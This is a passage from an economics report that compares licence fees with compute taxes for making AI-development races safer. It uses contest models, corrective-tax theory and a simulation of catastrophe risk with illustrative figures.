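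The table below compares a licence fee with a compute tax for α = β = 0.5. The calculations are original and assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that if it does, it loses the prize and nothing more. Every row starts with five developers and a 90 percent chance that the winner's system is safe. The licence fee is large enough to leave three developers, and the compute tax is set at the rate that reduces total compute by the same amount, which is between 18 and 36 percent. The tax changes expected profits by about 1 percent or less, so all five developers stay unless one was barely breaking even.

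| How fast safety gets harder (θ) | No charge | Licence fee, three developers | Compute tax, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 91.2% |

The fee does more for safety than the tax when θ is 0 or 1, and the tax does more when θ is 2 or 3. The fee removes some developers, which eases the pressure on the rest. They devote a larger share of their compute to safety, but they also buy more compute and build more capable systems. When θ is 3, each remaining developer raises its safety share from 17 to 22 percent and buys 29 percent more compute, and the effect of the extra compute slightly outweighs that of the larger safety share.

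As in the earlier contest, the fee would look better if every developer could cause a disaster. Given the choices in the bottom row, the chance that all systems are safe would be 59 percent with no charge, 63 percent with the tax and 73 percent with the fee.

### More developers with fixed resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that firms' resources are fixed. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI.

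If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the conditional disaster risk rises. Each firm expects to gain from AGI being achieved if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level they all race even though each expects to lose.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on conditional disaster risk depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety because firms can spend more on safety as well as capability, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work. When there are many, extra resources increase the risk.

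The paper varies resources rather than taxes, so the effects of a compute tax have to be inferred. If a firm has a fixed budget, a tax reduces the compute it can buy, which is like reducing its resources. The tax should therefore delay AGI, and make it more dangerous below the critical number and safer above it.

The likely reason is that firms that look forward to AGI lose out when safety work delays it, while firms that dread AGI benefit from the delay. When firms look forward to AGI and have plenty of compute, the wait is short anyway, so they are willing to do more safety work. A tax lengthens the wait and makes them less willing. Firms that dread AGI have an extra reason to choose safety over speed, but one firm's restraint gains little time if its rivals have plenty of compute. A tax slows every firm down, which makes restraint more worthwhile.

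A small illustrative model gives the same pattern. The winner's system is safe with probability √s, where s is again the share of compute devoted to safety. If there is a disaster, every developer loses twice the value of the prize. Developers discount the future by 5 percent a year, and a developer that used one unit of compute entirely for speed would reach AGI at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| Developers | Compute each | Safety share | Conditional disaster risk | Expected wait |
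|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 66.9% | 18.2% | 6 years |
| 5 | 0.5 | 67.8% | 17.7% | 12 years |
| 2 | 1 | 72.4% | 14.9% | 18 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 71.8% | 15.3% | 35 years |
| 2 | 2.5 | 73.4% | 14.4% | 7.5 years |

The critical number of developers, above which a compute tax lowers the risk, is between two and three here. A 100 percent tax, which halves the compute a fixed budget can buy, lowers the risk from 18.2 to 17.7 percent when there are five developers and raises it from 14.9 to 15.3 percent when there are two. Reducing the number of developers from five to two has a much larger effect than the tax, lowering the risk from 18.2 to 14.9 percent when compute is untaxed.

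As in the earlier example with fixed budgets, a flat fee has the larger effect only if it makes somebody leave.

In the UChicago Harris account, Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, concludes that taxing or restricting resources isn't always the answer, and that governments could instead limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. The bottom row of the table gives an example, in which the two remaining developers receive all the compute that five used to have. The risk falls by another half a percentage point, to 14.4 percent, but the expected wait drops from 18 years to seven and a half. That could be a bad trade if society needs the extra years to prepare.

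The paper finds that a cautious public project can improve outcomes in some cases, so it does not treat every new entrant as a danger. UChicago Harris describes how such a project could encourage private firms to be more careful. A flat licence fee that kept out this kind of project would reduce the number of developers by excluding one that might have made the race safer.

### Why developers join a race they expect to lose from

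The usual free-entry assumption fails if a disaster also harms developers who stay out. Each developer then compares joining the race with watching others race, and both options may be bad.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, and five developers have equal chances of winning it and each spend $5 billion on compute. There is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would cost each developer $100 billion whether or not it took part. A developer that joins expects to win $16 billion (one fifth of 80 percent of the prize), lose $20 billion to a possible disaster and pay $5 billion for compute. Overall, it expects to lose $9 billion. If it stays out and the risk remains at 20 percent, it expects to lose $20 billion, so it joins.

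Only a licence fee of more than $11 billion would keep this developer out of the race. If staying out protected it from the disaster, no fee would be needed, because joining carries an expected loss of $9 billion. A government that looked only at that loss might conclude that a token fee would be enough.

A worse disaster would not change the necessary fee. If the disaster cost each developer $1 trillion, the payoffs from joining and staying out would both fall by $180 billion, and the fee would still be $11 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about when players deploy AGI. The shared loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so its size does not deter them.

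The cancellation is complete only if one developer's exit leaves the risk unchanged. If the fifth developer's exit would reduce the risk to 18 percent, its expected loss from staying out would be $18 billion, and a fee of just over $9 billion would be enough to deter it. With the $1 trillion disaster, the same reduction in risk would be worth $20 billion to the developer. That is more than the $16 billion it could expect to win by joining, so it would stay out without a fee. Developers that don't believe their own exit would reduce the risk are therefore the hardest to deter.

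Removing the next developer would also take a larger fee, because each remaining developer has a better chance of winning and more to give up. With four in the race and a risk of 18 percent, each expects to win $20.5 billion. If another exit would reduce the risk to 16 percent, the fee would have to exceed $13.5 billion. These sums are far above the $130 million in the earlier example. A compute tax is even less likely to drive out a developer that can respond by buying less compute.

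### When two developers are worse than five

Polborn, who later co-wrote the fixed-resources paper, first published a model in which adding developers can make the race safer. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in the contest but raise the chance of crossing an unknown threshold, and if any player crosses it, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A single developer would be safer than two, but beyond two, additional competitors reduce recklessness as long as the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

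Slightly loosening restrictions raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. With more players, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe would harm each player just as much. If a licence fee reduced the number of players from five to two, the incentive to loosen restrictions would rise by more than half.

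The result changes for larger prizes, because Polborn's condition also depends on the value of the prize relative to the loss. If the prize is worth ten times the loss, the temptation peaks at four players, and going from five players to two reduces the temptation by 22 percent. So this counterexample applies mainly to developers that fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win.

The important difference between Polborn's model and the fixed-resources example is how much of the danger each developer causes. In the example, a developer's carelessness matters only if that developer wins, so adding rivals reduces both the reward for speed and the benefit of its own safety work. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer endangers everyone whether it wins or not, so adding rivals reduces only the reward. Gan's model is closer to the fixed-resources example. As labs join, each lab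 takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates, although Gan notes that the share of compute going to frontier research can fall if each new frontier carries a fixed hazard.

In Polborn's model, all players also end up with the same restrictions, and the most reckless player, the one that values winning most relative to avoiding a catastrophe, determines how loose those can be. The others gain nothing by being stricter, since they would lose the contest without lowering the risk. If all developers fear a catastrophe equally, the most reckless one would also pay the most to stay in the race, so a flat fee would remove it last.

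### When too few firms release early

Choi and colleagues find that competition can lead to too little entry as well as too much. By entry they mean releasing a product early, not joining the race. The number of firms in their model is fixed at two.

Each of the two firms can release its system in the first period or wait and run a beta test, which gives an imperfect signal of whether the system is safe. A firm that releases early captures more of the market. Early release also shows everyone whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe system in the second period. Because the firms use similar technology, each can learn from the other's experience.

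If beta tests are perfect, nobody learns anything extra from an early release, and any rush comes only from wanting to be first. If tests are poor and the technologies are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk. Both might then wait, even though they would earn more in total if both released early. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome can shift from a race to the bottom to too little entry, and then to a point where both firms correctly wait.

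A charge due at release would help in the first situation and discourage useful experiments in the second. But "too little" is judged by the firms' joint profit. When a disaster would do great harm to society, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best for neither firm to release early. The finding is therefore a weak argument against charging developers of systems that could cause a catastrophe, and a stronger argument against a charge on products whose failures are limited and reversible. It also has little bearing on a compute tax, although a tax that made testing more expensive could lead firms to learn less before release.

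### How far rivalry can push developers

In the models described so far, developers choose once. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that watch each other over time. Both advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop, after which it can't restart. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and comes from developing it further, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped.

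A firm that assumed its rival's technology would stay at its current level would keep advancing as long as the proportional gain in profit was greater than the risk. Competition can't push the firms past the point where such a firm would stop, because once they reach it, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. The firms also won't stop earlier than a firm whose rival had never advanced, which *Racing to Ruin* calls the monopoly benchmark.

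Suppose a firm's profit is its share of total technological strength, strength grows at 20 percent a year, and the annual disaster risk rises by one percentage point with each year of development. With these invented figures, two firms stop developing after between about five and ten years. The chance of a disaster by then is 13 percent at the lower limit and 39 percent at the upper one. Adding a second firm can therefore make the race much more dangerous, but both firms still stop eventually.

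The upper limit also applies to more than two firms. In this example it is 16 years for five firms, with a 72 percent chance of disaster, and it stays below 20 years for any number of firms. A licence fee that reduced the number of firms from five to two would lower the limit to 10 years.

The model doesn't include a price for compute, so the effect of a tax is again an inference. If a tax slowed every firm by the same proportion, firms would stop at the same level of technology as they would without it, and would run the same total risk over a longer period. But a firm stops owing the tax when it stops training, which gives it a reason to stop at a lower level. A one-time upfront licence fee doesn't give it that reason, but an annual fee owed only by active developers would.

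The upper limit depends on firms seeing each other stop and believing that the others will respond sensibly. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens, because stopping alone achieves too little. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a type that never stops, racing forever is the only equilibrium. A compute tax might help where a licence fee would not, because collecting it requires measuring each developer's compute, and publishing those measurements could show rivals when a developer had slowed down. However, when trust is at an intermediate level, somewhat faster detection can tempt a firm to wait for the other to stop first.

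In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Racing at full speed is an equilibrium if the risk is low, and keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium if the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, the same two firms could do either. The effect of a licence fee or compute tax would then depend partly on what each firm expected the other to do, even with the number of firms and the price of compute held fixed.

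### Which assumption makes which margin matter

The table lists the assumptions that change the comparison. Where a model has no price for compute, its entry on taxes is an inference. Most entries on fees follow from how the models treat the number of developers.

| Assumption | Margin that matters more | Licence fee that removes developers | Compute tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner can cause a disaster, and safety gets harder slowly as capability grows (θ below α/β), in Jensen and colleagues' equations with entry added | Entry | Raises safety | Lowers safety |
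| The same, but safety gets harder quickly (θ well above α/β) | Intensity | Has little effect or slightly lowers safety | Raises safety |
| Resources are fixed and developers are below the critical number, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Entry | Lowers conditional disaster risk | Raises conditional disaster risk but delays AGI |
| Resources are fixed and developers are above the critical number | Entry, with some help from intensity | Lowers conditional disaster risk | Lowers conditional disaster risk and delays AGI |
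| A disaster harms developers that stay out | Entry, but hard to change | Must roughly match the expected winnings to work | Unlikely to make anyone leave |
| Any developer can endanger everyone, and the loss is large compared with the prize, in Polborn | Entry, in the opposite direction | Raises recklessness unless only one developer remains | Not in the model |
| Firms learn from each other's early releases, in Choi and colleagues | Timing of release | Not in the model, but a fee due at release discourages both rushing and experimenting | May reduce testing |
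| Firms see each other stop and trust each other to respond, in *Racing to Ruin* | Both | Lowers the limit on how far they go | Gives each firm a reason to stop sooner |

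## When corrective tax theory calls for one charge and when for two

In the AI race models, a charge can affect safety through the number of developers, the compute each one uses, or both. Pollution poses a similar problem, because total harm depends on how much each factory pollutes and on how many factories there are. Economists in the 1970s and 1980s disagreed about whether one corrective tax could get both right.

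### One tax and two quantities

Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, considered an industry of identical firms, each too small to affect the market price. In the short run, the number of firms is fixed, and a tax on each unit of output can bring every firm to the right size. In the long run, firms enter or leave until profits are zero, and competition pushes each one to the size at which its average cost is lowest. A tax of $5 a unit adds $5 to average cost at every size, so the lowest-cost size stays the same. The tax also raises the product's price, so customers buy less and some firms close, but the remaining firms end up the same size as before.

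An output tax alone is enough if harm depends only on the industry's total output. But a steel furnace may pollute when it starts up, however much steel it then makes. A few large mills would then pollute less than many small ones making the same amount of steel, and an output tax gives firms no reason to become larger. Carlton and Loury therefore add a lump sum, which each firm pays or receives regardless of its output. They prove that a tax and a lump sum together can always achieve the best outcome in their model.

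### Setting the two charges

The same reasoning can be applied to compute. Suppose n identical developers each use x units of compute and sell the results at a price of p per unit of compute. Each has costs of C(x), including the cost of entering, and together they cause expected harm to others of D(n, x). The best outcome meets two conditions:

p = C′(x) + Dₓ/n

p·x = C(x) + Dₙ

C′(x) is the cost of one more unit of compute. Dₓ is the harm added when every developer uses one more unit, so Dₓ/n is the harm from a single extra unit. Dₙ is the harm added by one more developer. The last unit of compute and the last developer should each be worth their cost plus the harm they add.

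With a compute tax of t and a licence fee of F, developers buy compute until p = C′(x) + t, and they enter until p·x = C(x) + t·x + F. These choices match the best outcome when

t = Dₓ/n

F = Dₙ − t·x.

Carlton and Loury derived this formula for output. The version for compute and the AI examples below are this report's own. The tax on each unit of compute equals the harm from one more unit, and a developer's total bill equals the harm from one more developer. The fee, F, is that second harm minus the developer's tax bill. If the tax bill is larger than the harm, F is negative and the government should pay developers to take part.

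### Four kinds of harm

In this table, a and b are positive constants.

| Expected harm | Compute tax per unit | Licence fee | Total bill per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·n·x | a | 0 | a·x |
| a·n·x² | 2a·x | −a·x² (a subsidy) | a·x² |
| a·n | 0 | a | a |
| b·n²·x | b·n | b·n·x | 2b·n·x |

If harm is a·n·x, every unit of compute is equally dangerous, whoever uses it. Ten small projects are as dangerous as one project ten times the size, so the government only needs to tax compute. Adding a licence fee would keep out developers whose work is worth more than the harm it does.

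If harm is a·n·x², doubling the size of a project quadruples its danger. This fits the view that the main threat comes from the largest training runs. The last unit of compute does twice as much harm as the average unit, so a tax at the right rate collects from each developer twice the harm it causes. The government should give half of the revenue back. Carlton and Loury solve a family of cases that includes this one, and show that exempting half of each firm's output from the tax would do this. Unlike a cash subsidy, an exemption is worthless to a firm that registers and then does nothing. A licence fee would be a mistake here, because it would leave fewer and larger projects.

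If harm is a·n, each developer adds the same danger however much compute it uses. The risk of model theft is one example, if every developer has a dangerous model and they all guard their models equally well. Using less compute would not reduce that risk, so the right compute tax is zero. If each developer added a 0.1 percent annual chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the licence fee would be $1 billion a year.

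If harm is b·n²·x, each unit of compute becomes more dangerous as the number of developers grows, perhaps because rivals rush each other. A new developer adds the danger from its own compute and also makes everyone else's compute more dangerous. The tax covers only the first harm, so a fee of equal size has to cover the second. If five developers each use 100 million GPU-hours and the right tax is 10 cents an hour, each should pay $10 million in tax and a $10 million fee. With six developers, the right tax would be 12 cents an hour.

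### Taxing the harm itself

Other economists objected that Carlton and Loury had analysed a tax on the wrong thing. Kohn (1985), in *A General Equilibrium Analysis of the Optimal Number of Firms*, modelled a tax on emissions and found that setting it equal to the harm from one more unit of pollution led to the right number of firms. In a numerical example, the tax reduced the number of polluting firms from about 173 to 128. A higher tax would have left too few firms, and a lower tax too many.

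Kohn then published a comment on Carlton and Loury's paper, arguing that a tax on emissions needs no accompanying lump sum. According to Wikipedia's article *Pigovian tax*, Carlton and Loury replied that they had been discussing a tax on output rather than emissions, and that either tax could succeed alone in some cases. Kohn (1986), in *The Rate of Emission and the Optimal Scale of the Polluting Firm*, acknowledged misdescribing their tax.

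Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, explains why an emissions tax can correct both the number of firms and their size. If each of n firms emits e and harm depends only on total emissions, n·e, then one more small firm adds harm equal to e times the harm per unit. This is exactly its tax bill, so the formula gives a fee of zero. The tax also corrects firm size, because a steel mill that pays for its actual pollution has a reason to grow if that spreads the start-up pollution over more steel.

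Spulber argues that the number of firms cannot cause damage by itself, since only emissions do. Peretto (2006), in *Effluent taxes, market structure*, treats this as a special case. Firms that make different products emit different pollutants, which may react with each other, so the number of firms can affect the damage even if total emissions stay the same.

For AI, the closest thing to emissions is the amount each developer adds to the probability of a disaster. If a government could measure that and charge for it, it would not need a separate fee for small developers in any of the first three cases in the table. The charge would also reduce the pressure rivals put on each other to take risks, because each would pay for the risks it took. A fee might still be necessary if the danger came from different developers' systems interacting, as Peretto's pollutants do.

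### What a compute tax resembles

A compute tax is a tax on an input. In Spulber's model, firms use some inputs that cause pollution and others that reduce it. An output tax doesn't change their choice among inputs, so it gives them no reason to clean up. A tax on a single input does change that choice, though not always for the better.

A compute tax raises the cost of safety research as well as the cost of building dangerous systems, because both use compute. Developers can also respond by hiring more researchers to find better algorithms, which would let them build an equally dangerous system with less compute and pay less tax.

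A compute tax would work like a tax on harm if each unit of compute were about equally dangerous. The equivalent assumption for factories is often reasonable. Kohn notes that official US figures from the 1970s treated emissions from most manufacturing processes as proportional to output. But in diesel generators on ships, emissions of some pollutants per gallon of fuel fell and then rose with generator size. For AI, the corresponding question is how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable, which is θ in Jensen and colleagues' model.

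Taxing something only loosely related to a harm can lose much of the benefit of taxing the harm directly. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf calculated that, under assumptions they considered plausible, a tax on output would bring less than half the gain of a tax on emissions. Their figure is for pollution, and the loss from taxing compute could be smaller or larger.

### Why a limit on each developer invites entry

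A government could limit the harm each developer causes instead of charging for it. Spulber finds that such limits lead to too many firms, even if they are set at exactly what each firm should emit in the best outcome.

Suppose the best outcome has four developers, each creating 10 units of risk and paying a tax of $40 million for it. If the government instead allows each developer 10 units free, each saves $40 million. The extra profit attracts newcomers, and six developers would create 60 units of risk instead of 40. Each developer also sells less than it should, because the newcomers drive down the price. To keep the total at 40, the government would have to reduce each developer's allowance. Spulber expects existing firms to respond by asking for restrictions on entry.

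Tradable permits avoid the problem because the government fixes the total and newcomers have to buy permits. A licence fee could also solve it. If each developer had to pay $40 million for its 10 units, entering would be no more profitable than under the tax, and only four would enter. This is a good argument for a licence fee alongside a safety standard, since a standard controls what each developer does but not how many developers there are.

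### When firms choose how careful to be

In Carlton and Loury's model, firms can reduce harm only by producing less. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, also lets them spend money to make accidents less likely, and finds that a tax on output and a subsidy for safety, each set at the apparently correct rate, do not lead to the right number of firms.

The subsidy in Hamilton's model works as a charge on the remaining risk. Suppose a disaster at one developer would do $100 million of harm, the harm is proportional to the developer's output, and the chance of a disaster is 10 percent. The output tax collects the expected harm of $10 million, and the charge on risk collects the same amount again. Both rates are right for decisions about one more unit of output or of safety, but the developer pays twice for the same harm, so too few developers enter. A government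 could fix this by returning $10 million to each developer as a lump sum.

In Hamilton's model, a fine for accidents plus a subsidy or tax on safety produces the best outcome. So does strict liability, which makes a firm pay for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Neither needs a licence fee, but both assume that firms can pay. A developer with $50 billion that caused a $1 trillion disaster could cover only 5 percent of the harm. Charges collected in advance are most useful for disasters of this size, but neither a flat fee nor a compute tax rewards a developer for being careful.

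Paying developers to be careful creates a different problem. Kohn explains in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* that a subsidy for each unit of pollution avoided attracts too many firms and makes each one too small, and that total pollution can rise. A government that paid AI developers for safety work could likewise make joining the race more attractive. A licence fee about as large as the average subsidy would remove that extra incentive to enter and still reward developers that did more safety work than others.

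### When each developer is large

Spulber's result depends on firms being small enough that one more firm hardly changes the harm from each unit of pollution. That assumption poorly describes an industry in which a few developers use most of the compute.

Collinge and Oates (1982), in *Efficiency in Pollution Control in the Short and Long Runs*, show that a single tax per unit can close a firm whose work is worth more than the harm it does. Suppose a country has one developer, whose first block of compute does $10 million of expected harm, its second $20 million and its third $30 million. If the developer should use all three blocks, the right tax is $30 million a block, the harm from the third. It then pays $90 million for $60 million of harm. If it earned $80 million before tax, it would close, even though its work was worth $20 million more than the harm.

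A fixed subsidy of $30 million would correct the overcharge. If each block did less harm than the one before, the tax would collect too little, and a fixed fee would need to make up the difference. So whether a large developer should pay a fee or receive a subsidy depends on whether each additional block does less harm or more than the one before.

Collinge and Oates doubt that governments would like fixed payments of this kind. They propose numbered permits, each allowing one unit of pollution. The rent on each permit would equal the harm its unit would add if all the lower-numbered permits were already in use. Firms could trade the permits, so the government would not have to decide who deserved the cheap ones. *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* offers a related proposal, a tax rate that rises with total emissions.

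Large developers also have reason to consider how their own choices affect the total risk they face. Karp (2025) models a limited number of polluters, each harmed by everyone's emissions, and finds that the choice between a tax and a quota depends partly on their number.

### Market power and excess entry

Large developers can also influence prices, which creates problems even when their products are harmless. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston (1986) show that too many firms may enter a market where each must pay a fixed cost to start. A newcomer takes some of its customers from existing firms, which economists call business stealing. The newcomer gains that revenue, but society gains little from the switch because the existing firms could already serve those customers.

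The following example is original. Suppose developers can charge 12 − Q per unit above their running costs when they sell Q units of AI services in total, and each pays 3 to enter. Each chooses how much to sell, knowing that selling more lowers the price. With n developers, each sells 12/(n + 1) units and earns the square of that amount before subtracting its entry cost. Five enter, because a sixth would earn only 2.94, which is less than the entry cost.

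But three developers would be better for society. When a fourth joins, it earns 5.76 and customers gain 5.58 from lower prices, while the other three developers lose 9.72 between them. The total gain is 1.62, less than the entry cost of 3. A licence fee would therefore be useful even if AI posed no danger. The Tullock contest is an extreme case, because a newcomer does not enlarge the prize and everything it expects to win comes from its rivals.

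Market power also affects the right tax. Developers that can influence the price already sell too little to keep it high, and a tax makes them sell even less. Vetter (2001), in *Environmental Taxes in Monopolistic Competition*, credits the economist James Buchanan with the argument that taxing a monopoly for the full harm it does could leave society worse off.

Now suppose each unit of AI services causes 4 of expected harm. If developers could not influence the price, this would be the a·n·x case, with a tax of 4 per unit and no fee, but market power changes the result.

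| Charge | Developers | Units sold | Expected harm | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Tax of 4 per unit | 3 | 6 | 24 | 21 |
| Licence fee of 7 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 26 |

Net benefit is the value to customers, developers and the government, minus entry costs and expected harm. The fee gives the higher net benefit because it saves entry costs and leaves sales at the best level, 8 units. The tax reduces harm more, so a government that cared only about safety would choose it, but one that also valued the services would choose the fee. If the harm were 8 per unit, the tax would give the higher net benefit. The same fee would leave society 6 worse off than having no industry, while a tax of 8 would leave one developer and a net benefit of 3.

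With a fixed number of developers, the best tax in this example would be below the harm of 4 per unit, at 2.4 with five developers and zero with two. Free entry is a reason for a higher tax, because the tax also removes surplus developers. If the number of developers didn't have to be a whole number, the reduction and the increase would exactly cancel here, and the best tax without a licence fee would be 4. The exact cancellation depends on the price falling in a straight line as sales rise.

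Entry can also be too low when each firm sells a different product. In Vetter's model of such a market, a tax equal to the full harm leaves too few firms. The best tax is lower but still leaves too few, and a licence fee would reduce their number further. Long and Soubeyran (2001), in *Emission Taxes and Standards for an Asymmetric Oligopoly*, find that a government may have to treat even identical firms differently to reach the best outcome, which a uniform fee or tax does not do.

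In Peretto's model, firms sell different products, can enter the market freely and do research that reduces emissions. The best policy combines an emissions tax with a charge for entry if more variety adds more to pollution than to consumers' satisfaction, or a subsidy for entry if it adds less. A flat emissions tax in this model produces more and smaller firms, whereas the tax in the table reduced the number of firms from five to three.

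A developer that sells a near-copy of the leading model mostly takes customers from other developers. One that develops a safer kind of system may be worth having even if it adds some risk, but both would pay the same flat licence fee.

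## A calibrated simulation of fewer developers and costlier compute

The corrective formulas need a figure for the harm that faster development adds. Nobody has measured that harm, but Gan works through a scenario with assumed numbers in enough detail to compare removing a developer with charging for research compute.

### How the model works

The race covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer, or lab, has its own stock of compute, which doubles every six months regardless of what the lab does. The lab chooses a research share, the fraction of its compute used to make models more capable, and keeps it fixed throughout the race. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

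Halving a lab's research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22. The delay is small because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Delay can help because safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazard. A year of research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard by 64 percent. Safety knowledge has cut the hazard to 21 percent of what it would otherwise be by the end of an 18-month takeoff period, and to 9 percent by the end of a 28-month one. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

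If there is no catastrophe, every lab has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. Unlike in the Tullock contest, a lab's odds of winning depend on the gaps between arrival dates, so the odds don't change if every lab arrives a month earlier. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. In the baseline, κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

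When identical labs each choose their own research share, they settle where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

V, the value of a month, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, Π/(Π + NB).

The right-hand side is the reduction in hazard that a month's delay must bring before a racing lab will accept the delay. By arriving a month earlier, a lab gains r from not waiting and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning. It also adds to the hazard, but counts only 1/N of the addition, because the baseline assumes each lab's systems account for 1/N of the industry's danger. Setting the total gain equal to V/N and multiplying by N gives the condition.

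With three labs, the hurdle is 8.25 percent a month, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest for the prize. If a common rule instead sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month. It is lower because the rule counts all of the hazard to the labs, and because one of them wins the prize at any common speed.

| Labs | Hurdle (percent a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
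|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 10.6 or 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | Delay limit decides | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the third lab reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 22 percentage points, but removing the fifth has no effect on it, because with four labs all the compute left over after safety work already goes into research.

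The common rule looks much better than a two-lab race only if the labs can take almost six years. With at most a year of delay, the best common rule gives a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, six percentage points below the two-lab race. A year is about how long China would need to catch up if American development stopped, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

### Assumed inputs

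The AI Futures Project is also the source of the 18-month takeoff period, the 75 percent risk and the three companies, which it offers "for the sake of example". It lists taxing and subsidising among the ways to slow development, but its own proposals rely on limits.

Gan chose the contest sensitivity so that three racing labs would put 50 percent of their compute into research. The three-lab row is therefore an input, and only the changes from it are results. The chance of catastrophe would have been 66 percent with a target of 25 percent and 79 percent with a target of 75 percent.

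The 50 percent figure may be low. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses Anthropic's stock-market filing to show that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, including free users, internal use and research. Anthropic also estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

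The weakest input is the productivity of safety research. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, nobody has measured it in units of hazard. The baseline value comes from assuming that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, a fee or tax that slowed the labs would only prolong the danger.

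The simulation measures speed and risk, but it cannot test whether a fee or a tax makes developers more careful, which was the main question in the contest and compute-price models. Labs in the simulation gain nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose their safety share, they would move all of their customers' compute into safety. Gan avoids this by fixing the share at 5 percent, and when a lab cuts back on research, the compute it frees goes to customers.

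### Matching the speed of a two-lab race with a tax

The simulation includes neither charge. The comparisons below are original calculations based on its equations and published results.

Suppose each of three labs pays a charge equal to a fraction m of its stake (its expected payoff) for every month it brings its arrival forward. The charge takes m off the gain from arriving a month earlier. Since each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, the hurdle falls by 3m. To slow three labs to the speed of two, the charge has to lower the hurdle from 8.25 to 5.0 percent, so m must be about 1.1 percent. If the model assumed that three labs put 25 percent of their compute into research, m would be 0.9 percent, and if it assumed 75 percent, m would be 1.2 percent.

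At a research share of 11 percent, one more percentage point brings arrival forward by about 0.63 months. The charge is therefore roughly 0.7 percent of a lab's stake for each extra percentage point of compute the lab devotes to research. If a stake is worth roughly the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), the charge would be about $10 billion per percentage point, or $110 billion for all 11 points.

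This calculation uses a first-order condition, which shows only that a lab wouldn't gain from a small change in speed. It is not a full solution of the game. A partial check tests larger changes using the risks published for other research shares. If its rivals stay at 11 percent, a lab facing this charge does not gain by moving to any of the shares tried, from 0.33 to 95 percent.

A larger charge can fail this check. With a charge m of 2.7 percent, the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent satisfies the first-order condition, but a lab could still raise its payoff by about 3 percent by moving to a share of 0.33 percent. A simple charge per month gained would not hold the labs to the common rule.

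A tax on each GPU-hour of research would also have to collect much more than $110 billion from each lab. A lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 11 percent reduces its total research compute by only about 28 percent, because it continues for almost ten more months with a growing stock of chips. Slowing down therefore saves it little tax. A tax per GPU-hour would have to take about 44 percent of each lab's stake to have the same effect on speed as a charge on the research share that takes 7.5 percent.

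The tax would also have to exempt compute that serves customers. Labs in this model can't reduce their total compute, so a tax on all of it would cost them the same however they used it and give them no reason to slow down.

### A fee large enough to remove the third lab

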